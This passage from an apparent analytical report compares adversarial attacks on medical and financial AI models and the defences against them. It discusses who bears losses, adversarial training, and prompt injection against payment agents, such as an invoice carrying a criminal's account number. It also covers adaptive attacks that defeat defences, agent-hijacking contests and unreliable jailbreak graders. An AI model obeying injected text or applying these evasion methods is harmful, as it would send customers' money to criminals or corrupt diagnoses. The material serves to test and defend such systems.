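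Requiring banks to refund victims may also weaken other companies' incentives to prevent fraud. UK Finance, which represents the banks and so has an interest in sharing the cost, complains that they are the only sector that has to reimburse victims, although two-thirds of authorised fraud cases begin online. The same problem arises when a bank rents a fraud detector, because the cloud provider that hosts it loses nothing when it fails, unless the provider's contract with the bank says otherwise.

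Refund rules that depend on whether a payment was authorised are hard to apply to payment agents. If planted text makes an agent send money to a criminal, the user authorised the agent but never approved the payment. A bank could classify the payment either way. The bank normally pays if the payment is unauthorised, but the customer may have fewer rights to a refund if it is authorised. PwC Legal suggests that European countries already interpret "authorisation" differently for ordinary payments.

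Medicine has no equivalent of the automatic refund, so a patient whose cancer was missed normally has to show that the doctor or hospital fell below an accepted standard of care and that this made the outcome worse. An attack would complicate both parts of the claim. The hospital could argue that it used an approved model correctly and that a criminal deceived it. The patient might also be unable to prove that anyone altered the scan, unless the hospital had kept a checksum of the original.

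A revised EU directive on product liability will let people injured by a defective AI model claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. The manufacturer can't reduce its liability on the grounds that an outsider exploited a weakness in the product. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but not purely financial losses, so a patient whose cancer a defective model missed could use it, but an applicant refused by a defective credit model could not.

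### How errors come to light

The errors also differ in how soon anyone discovers them.

| Error | When it usually comes to light | Who bears the first loss | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | Months or years later | Patient | Only if treatment still works |
| Overdiagnosed cancer | Almost never in an individual case | Patient, and whoever pays for treatment | Not after surgery |
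| False alarm at screening | Within weeks, after more tests | Patient, and whoever pays for the tests | Mostly |
| Missed card fraud | When the customer checks the account | Bank | Yes, with a refund |
| Missed investment scam | Sometimes years later | Customer, unless the bank refunds it | Partly |
| Blocked honest payment | At once | Customer | Usually |
| Wrongly refused loan | Almost never | Applicant | Rarely |

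Errors in detecting card fraud are the easiest to learn from, because millions of customers check their accounts and complain. Screening programmes have to wait longer to learn what they missed. The researchers in the MASAI trial could calculate sensitivity only after counting interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. Sánchez reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. A programme that started using a compromised model today might learn of the additional missed cancers only when the women affected developed symptoms or came back for their next scan.

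Some financial errors surface slowly. UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened. These scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual, so later, larger ones seem normal too.

The two errors that are almost never discovered are both false positives, where acting on the model's answer prevents anyone from checking whether it was right. Nobody can find out whether a tumour would have stayed harmless once a surgeon has removed it, or whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that the lender refused. An attacker who caused only these errors could continue for a long time, and the institution could retrain its model on the results without noticing.

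An error can also harm people other than the one it first affects. The clearest case in medicine is a missed infection, because the patient may infect others. Slawomirski and colleagues cite an estimate that for every coronavirus infection diagnosed in the United States in the first six months of the pandemic, nearly five went undiagnosed. In finance, a criminal who opens an account at one bank with a false identity can use it to receive money stolen from customers of many other banks. These effects are in addition to the correlated failures that can occur when institutions share a model.

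### Is it really lives against money?

The worst medical errors kill patients, and no financial error in the table is as bad as missing a cancer that was still curable. But these cases are a poor guide to most of the errors that models make, so they don't by themselves show that medical models need much stronger protection than financial ones.

Medical errors also cost the United States an estimated $870 billion a year, more than four times the FTC's highest estimate for consumer fraud. The figures are only roughly comparable because both are uncertain and the FTC's excludes bad loans and fraud against companies. Even so, the financial cost alone gives a health system good reason to worry about diagnostic errors.

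Many medical errors can also be put right, which makes them closer to a blocked card payment than to a missed stroke. In the MASAI trial, about 15 women in every 1,000 had a false alarm, more than twice the number in whom AI-supported reading found a cancer. A false alarm can mean weeks of worry and sometimes a biopsy, but most of these women return to normal life. Slawomirski and colleagues report that up to a third of people with an asthma diagnosis in England may not have the disease. A doctor who discovers the mistake can stop the inhalers.

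Some financial losses, though, are permanent. A refund of £158 settles most card frauds, but the British scheme pays at most £85,000 per claim, and a retired person who loses more than that has little time to earn back the rest. A buyer whose bank blocks the deposit on a house may lose the house, even if the bank releases the money the next day. Regulators in both sectors take some account of whether an error can be reversed, but a cost table with a single figure for each type of error doesn't show this.

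Errors in financial systems have caused grave harm by leading to false accusations. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to help choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate, and wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It demanded repayments that drove many of them into debt. More than a thousand children from the affected families were taken into care, though it is disputed how often the accusations were the cause. In Britain, the faulty Horizon accounting software showed shortfalls at local post offices that did not exist. More than 900 people were convicted, and some went to prison. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. No attacker was involved in either case, and Horizon did not use AI, but both systems produced false positives. A fraud detector's cost table might price each false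 positive at £20, which would not account for harm of this kind.

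## Which defences work, and do human reviewers catch what gets through?

Most technical defences stop only some attacks, and many reduce accuracy, need more computing power or make the system less convenient to use. Hospitals and banks often rely on a person to catch the rest. In experiments, physicians frequently fail to do so, and there is little evidence either way on bank staff.

### Training on attacked examples

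Adversarial training can make a model much harder to fool. The hardened models in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* stayed at least 57% accurate under attack, but they lost 2 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and took about ten times as much computing to train. For retinal scans, ordinary accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.6%. But on scans degraded by blur, noise or altered contrast, the hardened model scored 60.9% and the original 27.7%. A hospital with a mixture of scanners might therefore prefer the hardened model even if nobody attacks it. The test images were only 32 pixels square, so the figures may differ for full-size scans.

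Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combined it with artificial changes to the training images. Their models lost no accuracy on ordinary chest X-rays or mammograms, but lost a little on ultrasound.

Some attacks remain effective after such training. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes an attack that uses an image generator to alter X-rays. Even when attacked images made up 75% of the training data, the classifier's AUC under this attack was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

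In credit scoring, how well adversarial training works depends heavily on which attacks it includes. The table shows the share of eventual defaulters caught by one of the models Niewzwaag and colleagues tested.

| Training | Unaltered applications | One-step gradient attack | Smallest change that reverses the decision | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
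| With the one-step attack | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| With a mixture of attacks | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

The two hardened models caught more defaulters under the one-step attack than without it. The attack altered only the applications of people who later defaulted, and it moved their figures by a fixed amount, so the models probably learned to treat that shift as a sign of default. A real applicant who changed their figures by a different amount might not leave that sign.

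Training with the one-step attack also made the model miss more defaulters on unaltered applications, although its overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.6%. Most borrowers repay, so a model that flags fewer people can become more accurate while missing more defaults. The AUC hardly changed, so a lender could probably catch most of these extra defaulters by lowering the decision threshold. All these models predict default suspiciously well, perhaps because some field in the data reveals the outcome.

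In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues scored models on how well they ranked true cases above false ones (higher is better). On loan data, an attack confined to fields that borrowers control cut a neural network's score from 0.31 to 0.11. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.32. It helped less on two fraud datasets and did not help on a third, where results varied widely between runs.

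A hardened model can also help people attack other models. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 image classifiers and found that attacks computed on hardened models transferred better to other models than attacks computed on ordinary ones. A vendor that publishes a hardened model may therefore make it easier for attackers to develop attacks that work on its competitors' products.

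### Checks around the model

Some defences clean the input without changing the model. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* tested three such defences, including noise removal and random alterations to the image, on software that outlines nodules. None of them lowered the software's score on ordinary images by more than 0.0031 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a small drop in that score doesn't show that a defence protects against attacks. In *FraudBench*, replacing extreme values with more typical ones before scoring gave no reliable benefit, and on two of the datasets the model did worse under attack with this defence than without it. Small, plausible changes by an attacker leave few extreme values to replace.

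Another defence detects adversarial images by disturbing each image slightly and checking whether the model's answer changes. An adversarial image may lie just across the model's decision boundary, so a small disturbance can move it back. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports unusually high detection rates for a method of this kind in radiology, and claims that attackers can't adapt to it. That claim deserves caution, because attackers have beaten many earlier detectors by searching for images that fool both the model and the detector.

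Authentication has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how the attacker computed the change. The checksums that Finlayson and colleagues propose would reveal any change made to an image after capture, but not one made before. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* points out that someone could tamper with the slide holder or the glass coverslip before a tissue sample reaches the scanner. Patients seeking a second opinion may also upload slide images from their own devices. A lender can authenticate an applicant's income by getting the figure from the employer. Measurements of how much these checks reduce successful attacks are hard to find.

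Comparing several models helps if they fail on different cases. *NatGVD* (2025) tested this on detectors of software flaws. Attacks got past the three individual models 33%, 53% and 36% of the time, but past the combination only 17%. If the models had failed independently and one alarm had been enough, the figure would have been about 6%, so they shared some weaknesses. Combining models can also raise too many false alarms. If three fraud detectors each wrongly and independently block 1% of honest payments, a bank that acts on any single alarm will block almost 3%.

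In *FraudBench*, a combination of three different models was the most robust option on one card-fraud dataset but far less robust than a single undefended neural network on two others. A bank would need to test such a combination on its own data before relying on it.

Providers can also limit how many queries each customer sends, as Gerhart and Iyangar recommend. If an attack takes 1,000 queries and the limit is 50 a day, an attacker with one account needs 20 days, but an attacker with 20 accounts needs only one. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes a way to harden a group of models so that each successful attack takes more queries, which gives the provider more time to notice. There is little measured evidence on query limits, and the limits do little against attacks prepared on a stand-in model.

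### Separating instructions and restricting agents

Developers can reduce prompt injection by putting the user's instructions and outside material in separate channels and training the model to follow only the instructions in the first. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes several methods of this kind. In banking tests reported in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), training a small open model to ignore instructions in data cut the attack success rate from 27.1% to 1.4%. The model completed 25% of its tasks without an attack both before and after the training, but its completion rate under attack fell slightly, from 29% to 25%. Few banks would use an agent that fails at three out of four tasks. A newer training method raised the completion rate without attacks to 44%, but 5.6% of attacks succeeded.

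Separating instructions from data can't solve the whole problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), because false data can do harm without containing an instruction. If an invoice contains a criminal's account number, an agent that ignores every command in the invoice may still pay the criminal.

A more reliable defence is to restrict what the agent can do, whatever it has read. *CapLite* (2026) describes a check that stops an agent from filling sensitive fields with values that aren't in the user's request. This blocks the criminal's account number, but it would also block a legitimate one if the user had only said "pay the bill in this file". With the check, agents completed 25.6% of ordinary tasks. Without it, they completed 5.6 percentage points more, but 106 of 7,432 attacks (1.4%) succeeded.

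Whether such a check is worth having depends on how much a successful attack would cost. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks, 100 of which contain an attack, the check would prevent about 1.4 successful attacks and leave staff with an extra 560 tasks. At £5 of staff time per task, the extra work would cost £2,800, so the check would pay for itself if a successful attack cost more than about £2,000. An attack on a payment agent could easily cost more than that, but an attack on an agent that only books meeting rooms probably wouldn't.

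Better-targeted rules can interfere less with an agent's ordinary work. The defence that Zhao and colleagues built for OpenClaw included seven rules specific to the agent's environment, such as its cryptocurrency wallet and email account. With this defence, the agent lost little usefulness on a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks. However, somebody has to write such rules for each agent, and they protect only against what their author foresaw.

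### Physicians and a failing AI

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three forms of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice when a diagnostic AI system malfunctions. Eighteen final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system described as 96% accurate. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the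 last ten. In the last block, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six (12.5%) reported unprompted that they had noticed the decline, and 18 (37.5%) did when asked directly about changes in the system.

Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. Their unassisted accuracy stayed roughly level throughout, so harder recordings don't explain the decline. Judging first didn't help them resist the bad advice. In the last block, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, this is only weak evidence that judging first does harm.

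One possible reason is self-doubt. Participants who judged first became less confident in their initial answers, although these were no less accurate, and their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did.

The experiment has several limitations. All participants completed the four blocks in the same order, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the system may have affected the results. They worked in a quiet laboratory, without a patient to examine or any other clinical information. Few real systems drop from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. The experiment also simulated a malfunction, not an attack. An attacker who altered one patient's recording would not affect the AI's accuracy on other patients, so the physician would have even less reason to suspect an error.

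Physicians might do better if they could see what happened to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited physicians online and gave each 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because recovery rates were the same in both groups.

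| | Treatment raises recovery from 20% to 70% (105 physicians) | Treatment has no effect, 70% recover anyway (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Patients treated, "less sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 70 out of 100 | 68 out of 100 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 out of 100 | 47 out of 100 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

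Following the labels deprived the physicians of evidence. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. In the other group, they left about 13 patients untreated, and their average rating was almost exactly right. But a lack of comparisons can't explain the result of the second experiment, in which they left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and still rated a useless drug 47 out of 100.

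The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental. Vinas and colleagues accept that relying on it may have been reasonable at first. That reliance is harder to justify after 60 patients whose recoveries contradicted the labels.

### When review helps and when it does harm

Reviewers do catch some errors. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI's advice was always wrong, and participants scored 58%, so they rejected more than half of it. In the chest X-ray study, the altered images badly misled the classifier but left a clinician's interpretation unchanged in 95.9% of cases. This is encouraging, but the figure does not show whether the clinician would have overruled a wrong answer from the model.

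Wrong advice from an AI can make even experts less accurate than they would be alone. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. In a smaller study, ten British screening readers detected 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they read without its help, and 39% when they read with it. An attack that hides a tumour from a model could therefore make the radiologist more likely to miss it too.

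People can also lower accuracy when the AI is right. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants scored 81% with advice that was 90% accurate. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, while the model alone scored 92%. But review isn't always harmful. In the MASAI screening trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers with no more false alarms. They could look at the area the AI had flagged, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much of the work of making one.

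Warning reviewers about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, may not be enough. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make human overseers aware of this bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may think a printed notice is sufficient. Sánchez cites a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Wrong suggestions from a language model still made their reasoning less accurate. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

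### Fraud analysts, money-laundering reviewers and loan officers

There is much less evidence on how well bank staff catch a model's errors. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in a related field, cites the nearest comparison, a test in which ten expert reviewers accepted fake cyber threat reports as genuine as often as real ones. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and a threat report is quite different from a card payment or a loan application.

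How banks organise review is a bigger problem than their analysts' skill. Analysts mostly look at payments that the fraud detector has flagged, and a successful evasion attack produces no alert, so the payment never reaches them. In the test by Cartella and colleagues, no human checked the six altered frauds that the live system accepted. A radiologist who reads every scan at least has a chance to spot what the model missed.

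Reviewing alerts is still useful for finding false positives, but the work encourages inattention. In the earlier example of a bank that screens a million payments, 80 of about 10,080 alerts were real frauds. An analyst who dismissed every alert would be right more than 99% of the time but catch no fraud. Loan officers have a different problem, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

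### What makes review work better

Reviewers benefit most from information that the attacker hasn't touched. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who judged first could compare the AI's advice only with their own opinion of the same recording. A physician in a clinic could examine the patient or look at an earlier scan. A bank analyst could phone the customer on a number already in the bank's records, and a clerk could check a supplier's account details in the same way.

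Such checks take time. An analyst who handles 100 alerts in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which may not be enough to reach a customer. Banks can reserve these checks for large or unusual payments, but an attacker who learns the size limit can keep payments below it.

Some failures are visible only across many cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that clinicians can't judge a model's overall performance by seeing one patient at a time.

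A hospital could instead track how often its physicians and the AI disagree. Suppose physicians alone are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they will disagree in 26% of cases. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50%, they will disagree in half. Over 200 cases, disagreements would rise from about 52 to 100, which is far too many to be chance. For one physician with ten cases, they would rise from two or three to five, but even with a healthy system there is about a one in eleven chance of five or more. Physicians would have to record an opinion before seeing the AI's, so judging first can be useful to the hospital even if it doesn't help the individual physician. This monitoring would catch a general failure but not an attack on one patient.

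Someone must also have the authority to stop the system. A physician who overrules one wrong answer leaves the model running for the next patient, and a bank that discovers a fraud after an instant payment has gone through may not get the money back. Stopping is practical only if people can take over the work. In the MASAI trial, AI support cut the number of readings by 44%, so a clinic that switched it off would need to do almost 80% more readings than it did with AI. Its staff might also be out of practice. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 endoscopists who began using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, down from 28.4% before, although other changes over the same months could explain some of the drop.

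## How is resistance to attack tested, and what does a pass prove?

Human reviewers miss many of the errors that attacks cause, so a hospital or bank needs to know beforehand how often attacks on its model are likely to succeed. Testers find out by attacking the model themselves, and the result depends heavily on which attacks they try and what they count as success. Mathematical certificates avoid part of this problem because they cover every change up to a stated size, but that size is usually very small.

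### Describing the attacker

A test should start by describing the attacker's access, goal and budget, whether or not a regulator requires the test. For a card-fraud detector, the attacker might be a thief with stolen card details who sees only whether each payment goes through. The thief's goal is to get a fraudulent payment approved, and the budget is 20 attempts before the bank blocks the card.

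*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) provides a questionnaire for this step. For one kind of attacker at a time, such as an employee or a customer, the system's owner answers questions about how easily that person could alter the model's inputs and how much harm a wrong output would do. Software then ranks the possible attacks by risk, using success rates from published studies. The ranking can help a bank decide what to test first, but it can't replace a test, because many published attacks were on research models.

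A test can realistically limit an attacker's queries and changes to the input, but usually not the attacker's computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can beat it by renting a cluster of graphics processors for a day.

### What the attacker may change

In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues ran the same attack on the same neural networks under different rules for changing a record, to measure how much the rules affect the result. At first the attack could change any field, and the researchers threw out impossible records afterwards. They then made the attack correct each record as it went along, for example by recalculating the instalment when the loan amount changed. Finally, they also froze the fields that an attacker doesn't control. The table gives the average number of valid records that changed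 the model's decision.

| Rules for the attack | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change anything, discard impossible records afterwards | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the record after each step | 2,071 | 93.7 | 17 |
| Correct the record and change only what the attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13 |

A lender that used the first method would conclude that its model was almost immune to attack, but under the most realistic rules, the attack changed about one in ten decisions on the roughly 26,800 test loans. The first method mostly measures how often an attack that isn't designed to produce valid records produces one by chance.

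Freezing fields had opposite effects on loans and online payments. The payment model relied mainly on fields that a fraudster can't change, so freezing them stopped most of the attacks. The loan model relied on fields that borrowers fill in themselves, so freezing the other fields hardly changed the total number of altered decisions. But it made all the altered records valid, probably because the attack could no longer create contradictions in the credit-bureau data.

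The rules also changed which type of model looked best. When the attack on online payments could change anything, a neural network ranked first and XGBoost, a widely used model built from decision trees, ranked last. Discarding impossible records reversed the order. But the neural network scored 0.432 after discarding and 0.433 with no attack, so the second ranking probably reflects ordinary accuracy more than robustness. Zeng and colleagues didn't run the realistic version of the attack on XGBoost, because that version needs a gradient, which XGBoost doesn't provide. A bank therefore can't tell from these results which type of model would best withstand a real fraudster.

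The loan figure may also overstate the danger, because it includes any cases in which the attack made a good borrower look risky.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Many developers test a defence with a fixed collection of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences against prompt injection had let through as few as 1% of the old attacks but let through over 95% of the adapted ones.

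An experiment in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a similar result. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The team had developed the new attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the increase wasn't due to tailoring them to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including banking.

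These models and defences are old, and newer models resist attacks much better. The results still show how misleading a test with old attacks can be. A bank that reads "1% attack success" in a vendor's report should ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and tried to get around it.

### Counting harm as well as successes

Suppose 10 of 100 attacks on one payment agent succeed, but each success only makes it send a harmless email. On another agent, two of 100 attacks succeed, and each successful attack transfers £5,000 to a criminal. The second agent loses £10,000 despite its lower attack success rate.

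CAISI recommends reporting results for each kind of harm separately. The agent it tested carried out five malicious tasks 57% of the time on average, but the tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious program was one of the more successful attacks and one of the most dangerous.

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) proposes a single score for financial chatbots that accounts for severity. The paper uses 989 prompts that ask for help with financial misconduct. A harmful answer counts as 1/3 if its severity is low, 2/3 if medium and 1 if high. The score also rewards safe alternatives, penalises disagreement among graders and reduces the penalty for an answer that includes a legal or ethical disclaimer.

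These weights are too close together for a bank to use as a measure of loss. Applied to the two payment agents, they would give the first a penalty of 10 × 1/3 = 3.3 and the second 2, so the agent that lost £10,000 would still look safer. The discount for disclaimers is also hard to justify, because a criminal can ignore the disclaimer and use the rest of the answer. The experiments are more useful. Long conversations, in which the attacker adapted to each reply, produced harmful answers that were both more frequent and more severe, so a test with single questions can understate both frequency and severity.

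### No successes in 100 attempts

Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts to fool a model and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That is 37% if p is 1% and just under 5% if p is 3%. The test is therefore good evidence against a rate much above 3%, but weak evidence against a rate of 1%.

When n trials produce no events, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for judging drug trials in which no patient suffered a particular side effect, provided there are more than 30 patients. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, testers would need 3,000 attempted attacks without a success.

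An attack success rate of 3% can be serious if the attacker can keep trying. With 25 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53%. In CAISI's experiment, repeating each attack up to 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A hundred rewordings of one attack may all fail for the same reason, which would make them closer to one trial than to a hundred. The 3% limit also applies only to attacks like those tested. The old trials give no upper limit on how often a new method will work, so testers have to run new ones.

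### Red-teaming language models

Red-teamers test a language model by writing hostile messages or documents, watching how the model responds and adjusting their next attempt. They can automate this by having one language model write the attacks and another grade the target's answers. People still find methods that automated tools miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants, who beat the defences in every scenario they faced.

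Contests can also compare models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but much more often against some than others, and the more capable models weren't always more secure. Attacks that beat the most robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. A bank with a less robust model could therefore learn a lot by testing it with attacks that have beaten more robust ones.

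Because there are so many answers to assess, testers often use another language model to grade them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such graders with human labels on 6,642 answers from jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. It reports that on a balanced selection of harmful and harmless answers, the graders were right only slightly more often than chance, and that they sometimes all agreed on the wrong grade.

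This overstates how badly graders do in a typical test, because the researchers labelled only answers that another grader had already marked as harmful, leaving out plain refusals, which are easy to grade. People judged only 1,437 of these answers to be harmful, so most of that grader's alarms were false. False alarms particularly inflate the results of attacks that try thousands of variations and stop at the first apparent success. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, 10,000 failed attempts will produce about ten false successes.

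Graders can also miss successful attacks. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared several graders with human labels on 596 answers. Three general-purpose chat models used as graders flagged between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, so the same answers could make the tested model look almost perfectly safe or quite vulnerable, depending on the grader. Between 81% and 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful.

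Both papers recommend multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision. This removes false alarms but does nothing about missed successes. To correct for both, testers should also divide by the sensitivity:

true success rate = reported rate × precision / sensitivity.

If a grader with 90% precision and 6% sensitivity marks 2% of attacks as successful, the true success rate is about 30%. Correcting for precision alone would lower the estimate to 1.8%. Testers need a human-labelled sample to measure precision or sensitivity, and the sample should come from the same model and attacks as the test.

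Automated graders of medical answers sometimes flag safe answers and sometimes miss unsafe ones. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), physicians reviewed answers that one automated grader had rated unsafe and another had rated safe. The physicians considered the answer safe in all 46 cases they could judge. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that automated grading missed some failures that human reviewers caught, particularly when fluent writing hid a missing safety step.

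An automated grader can do well if it has something specific to check answers against. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), the grader compared each action a model proposed with a list written for that case. Its agreement with three physicians was 0.804 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, about the same as the physicians' agreement with one another (0.784). The grader was tested on medical consultations and might do worse on answers distorted by an attack.

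Human graders need checking too. The study of disputed answers excluded one of its three physicians, who had rated 87.8% of the answers in one set unsafe but only 5.8% in another, and had given nearly identical explanations for 79 of 90 answers.

### AI agents as security auditors

Few hospitals employ anyone who can run these tests. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) examined whether AI agents could run them. Each agent received a model that predicted either breast cancer or death in intensive care, some patient data and written instructions. The agent had to write code for two evasion attacks, a calibration check and a privacy attack designed to identify whose records were in the training data. It then combined the results into a score out of 100.

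Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs correctly, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%. The older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18 correctly, which is compatible with a true success rate from 39% to 80%. All 54 runs together cost about $47, which a hospital could afford.

The agents followed step-by-step instructions for each attack, so the study doesn't show whether they could find a weakness that the instructions missed. The instructions also had flaws. Two models trained to resist attack got a perfect score on the main evasion test. These models were built from decision trees and had no gradient from which to compute the attack, so the agents computed it on a simple substitute model. Eniolade acknowledges that the perfect scores may mean that the models were robust or that the substitute was a poor match for them.

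The combined score can also hide a serious failure. The main evasion test makes up 35% of it, so a model that failed that test completely but was perfect on everything else would score 65, just enough for a "conditional" rating instead of "not recommended".

### Proving that small changes can't matter

Tests can only show that particular attacks failed. A model has certified robustness on an input if there is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter its answer, whatever method the attacker uses. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get such a guarantee for large image classifiers.

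Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and asks the classifier to label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. If nearly all the copies get the same label, a small change to the original can't shift enough of them to overturn the majority. The certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × (z(p_A) − z(p_B)).

Here σ is the amount of noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and p_B is the share that get the runner-up. The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution, so z(0.99) = 2.33 because 99% of a bell curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01,

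R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58.

With two possible labels, the proof finds the worst possible classifier that fits these vote shares. If the attacker moves the image by a distance r, even that classifier gives the original label to a share of copies whose z-value is 2.33 − r/σ. This share is 87% at a distance of 0.3 and falls to 50% at 0.58, where the majority could change.

The true vote shares are unknown, so the software estimates them from a sample. By the rule of three, about 300 copies would all have to get the same label to show with 95% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99. The guarantee is therefore only as certain as the estimate, and each scan takes hundreds of times as much computing as classifying it once.

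### What a radius of 0.58 means for a scan

The radius is a total distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An attacker can use it up on a few pixels or spread it over many. For a greyscale scan of 224 by 224 pixels with 255 brightness steps, a radius of 0.58 covers these changes:

| Pixels changed equally | Change to each pixel, in brightness steps |
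|---|---|
| 1 | 148 |
| 100 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 |
| All 50,176 | 0.66 |

Nobody would notice if every pixel changed by a single step, but that change is outside the guarantee. Bortsova and colleagues limited their attacks on medical images to 1% of the brightness range. On this scan, that limit is a distance of 2.24, almost four times the radius. An attack of that size might still fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

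More noise allows a larger radius but hides detail that the classifier needs. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of everyday photographs, and accuracy without an attack was 67%. At a radius of 3, those figures fell to 12% and 44%. They point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, which helps with high-resolution scans. But noise that leaves a dog recognisable could hide a tiny calcium deposit on a mammogram.

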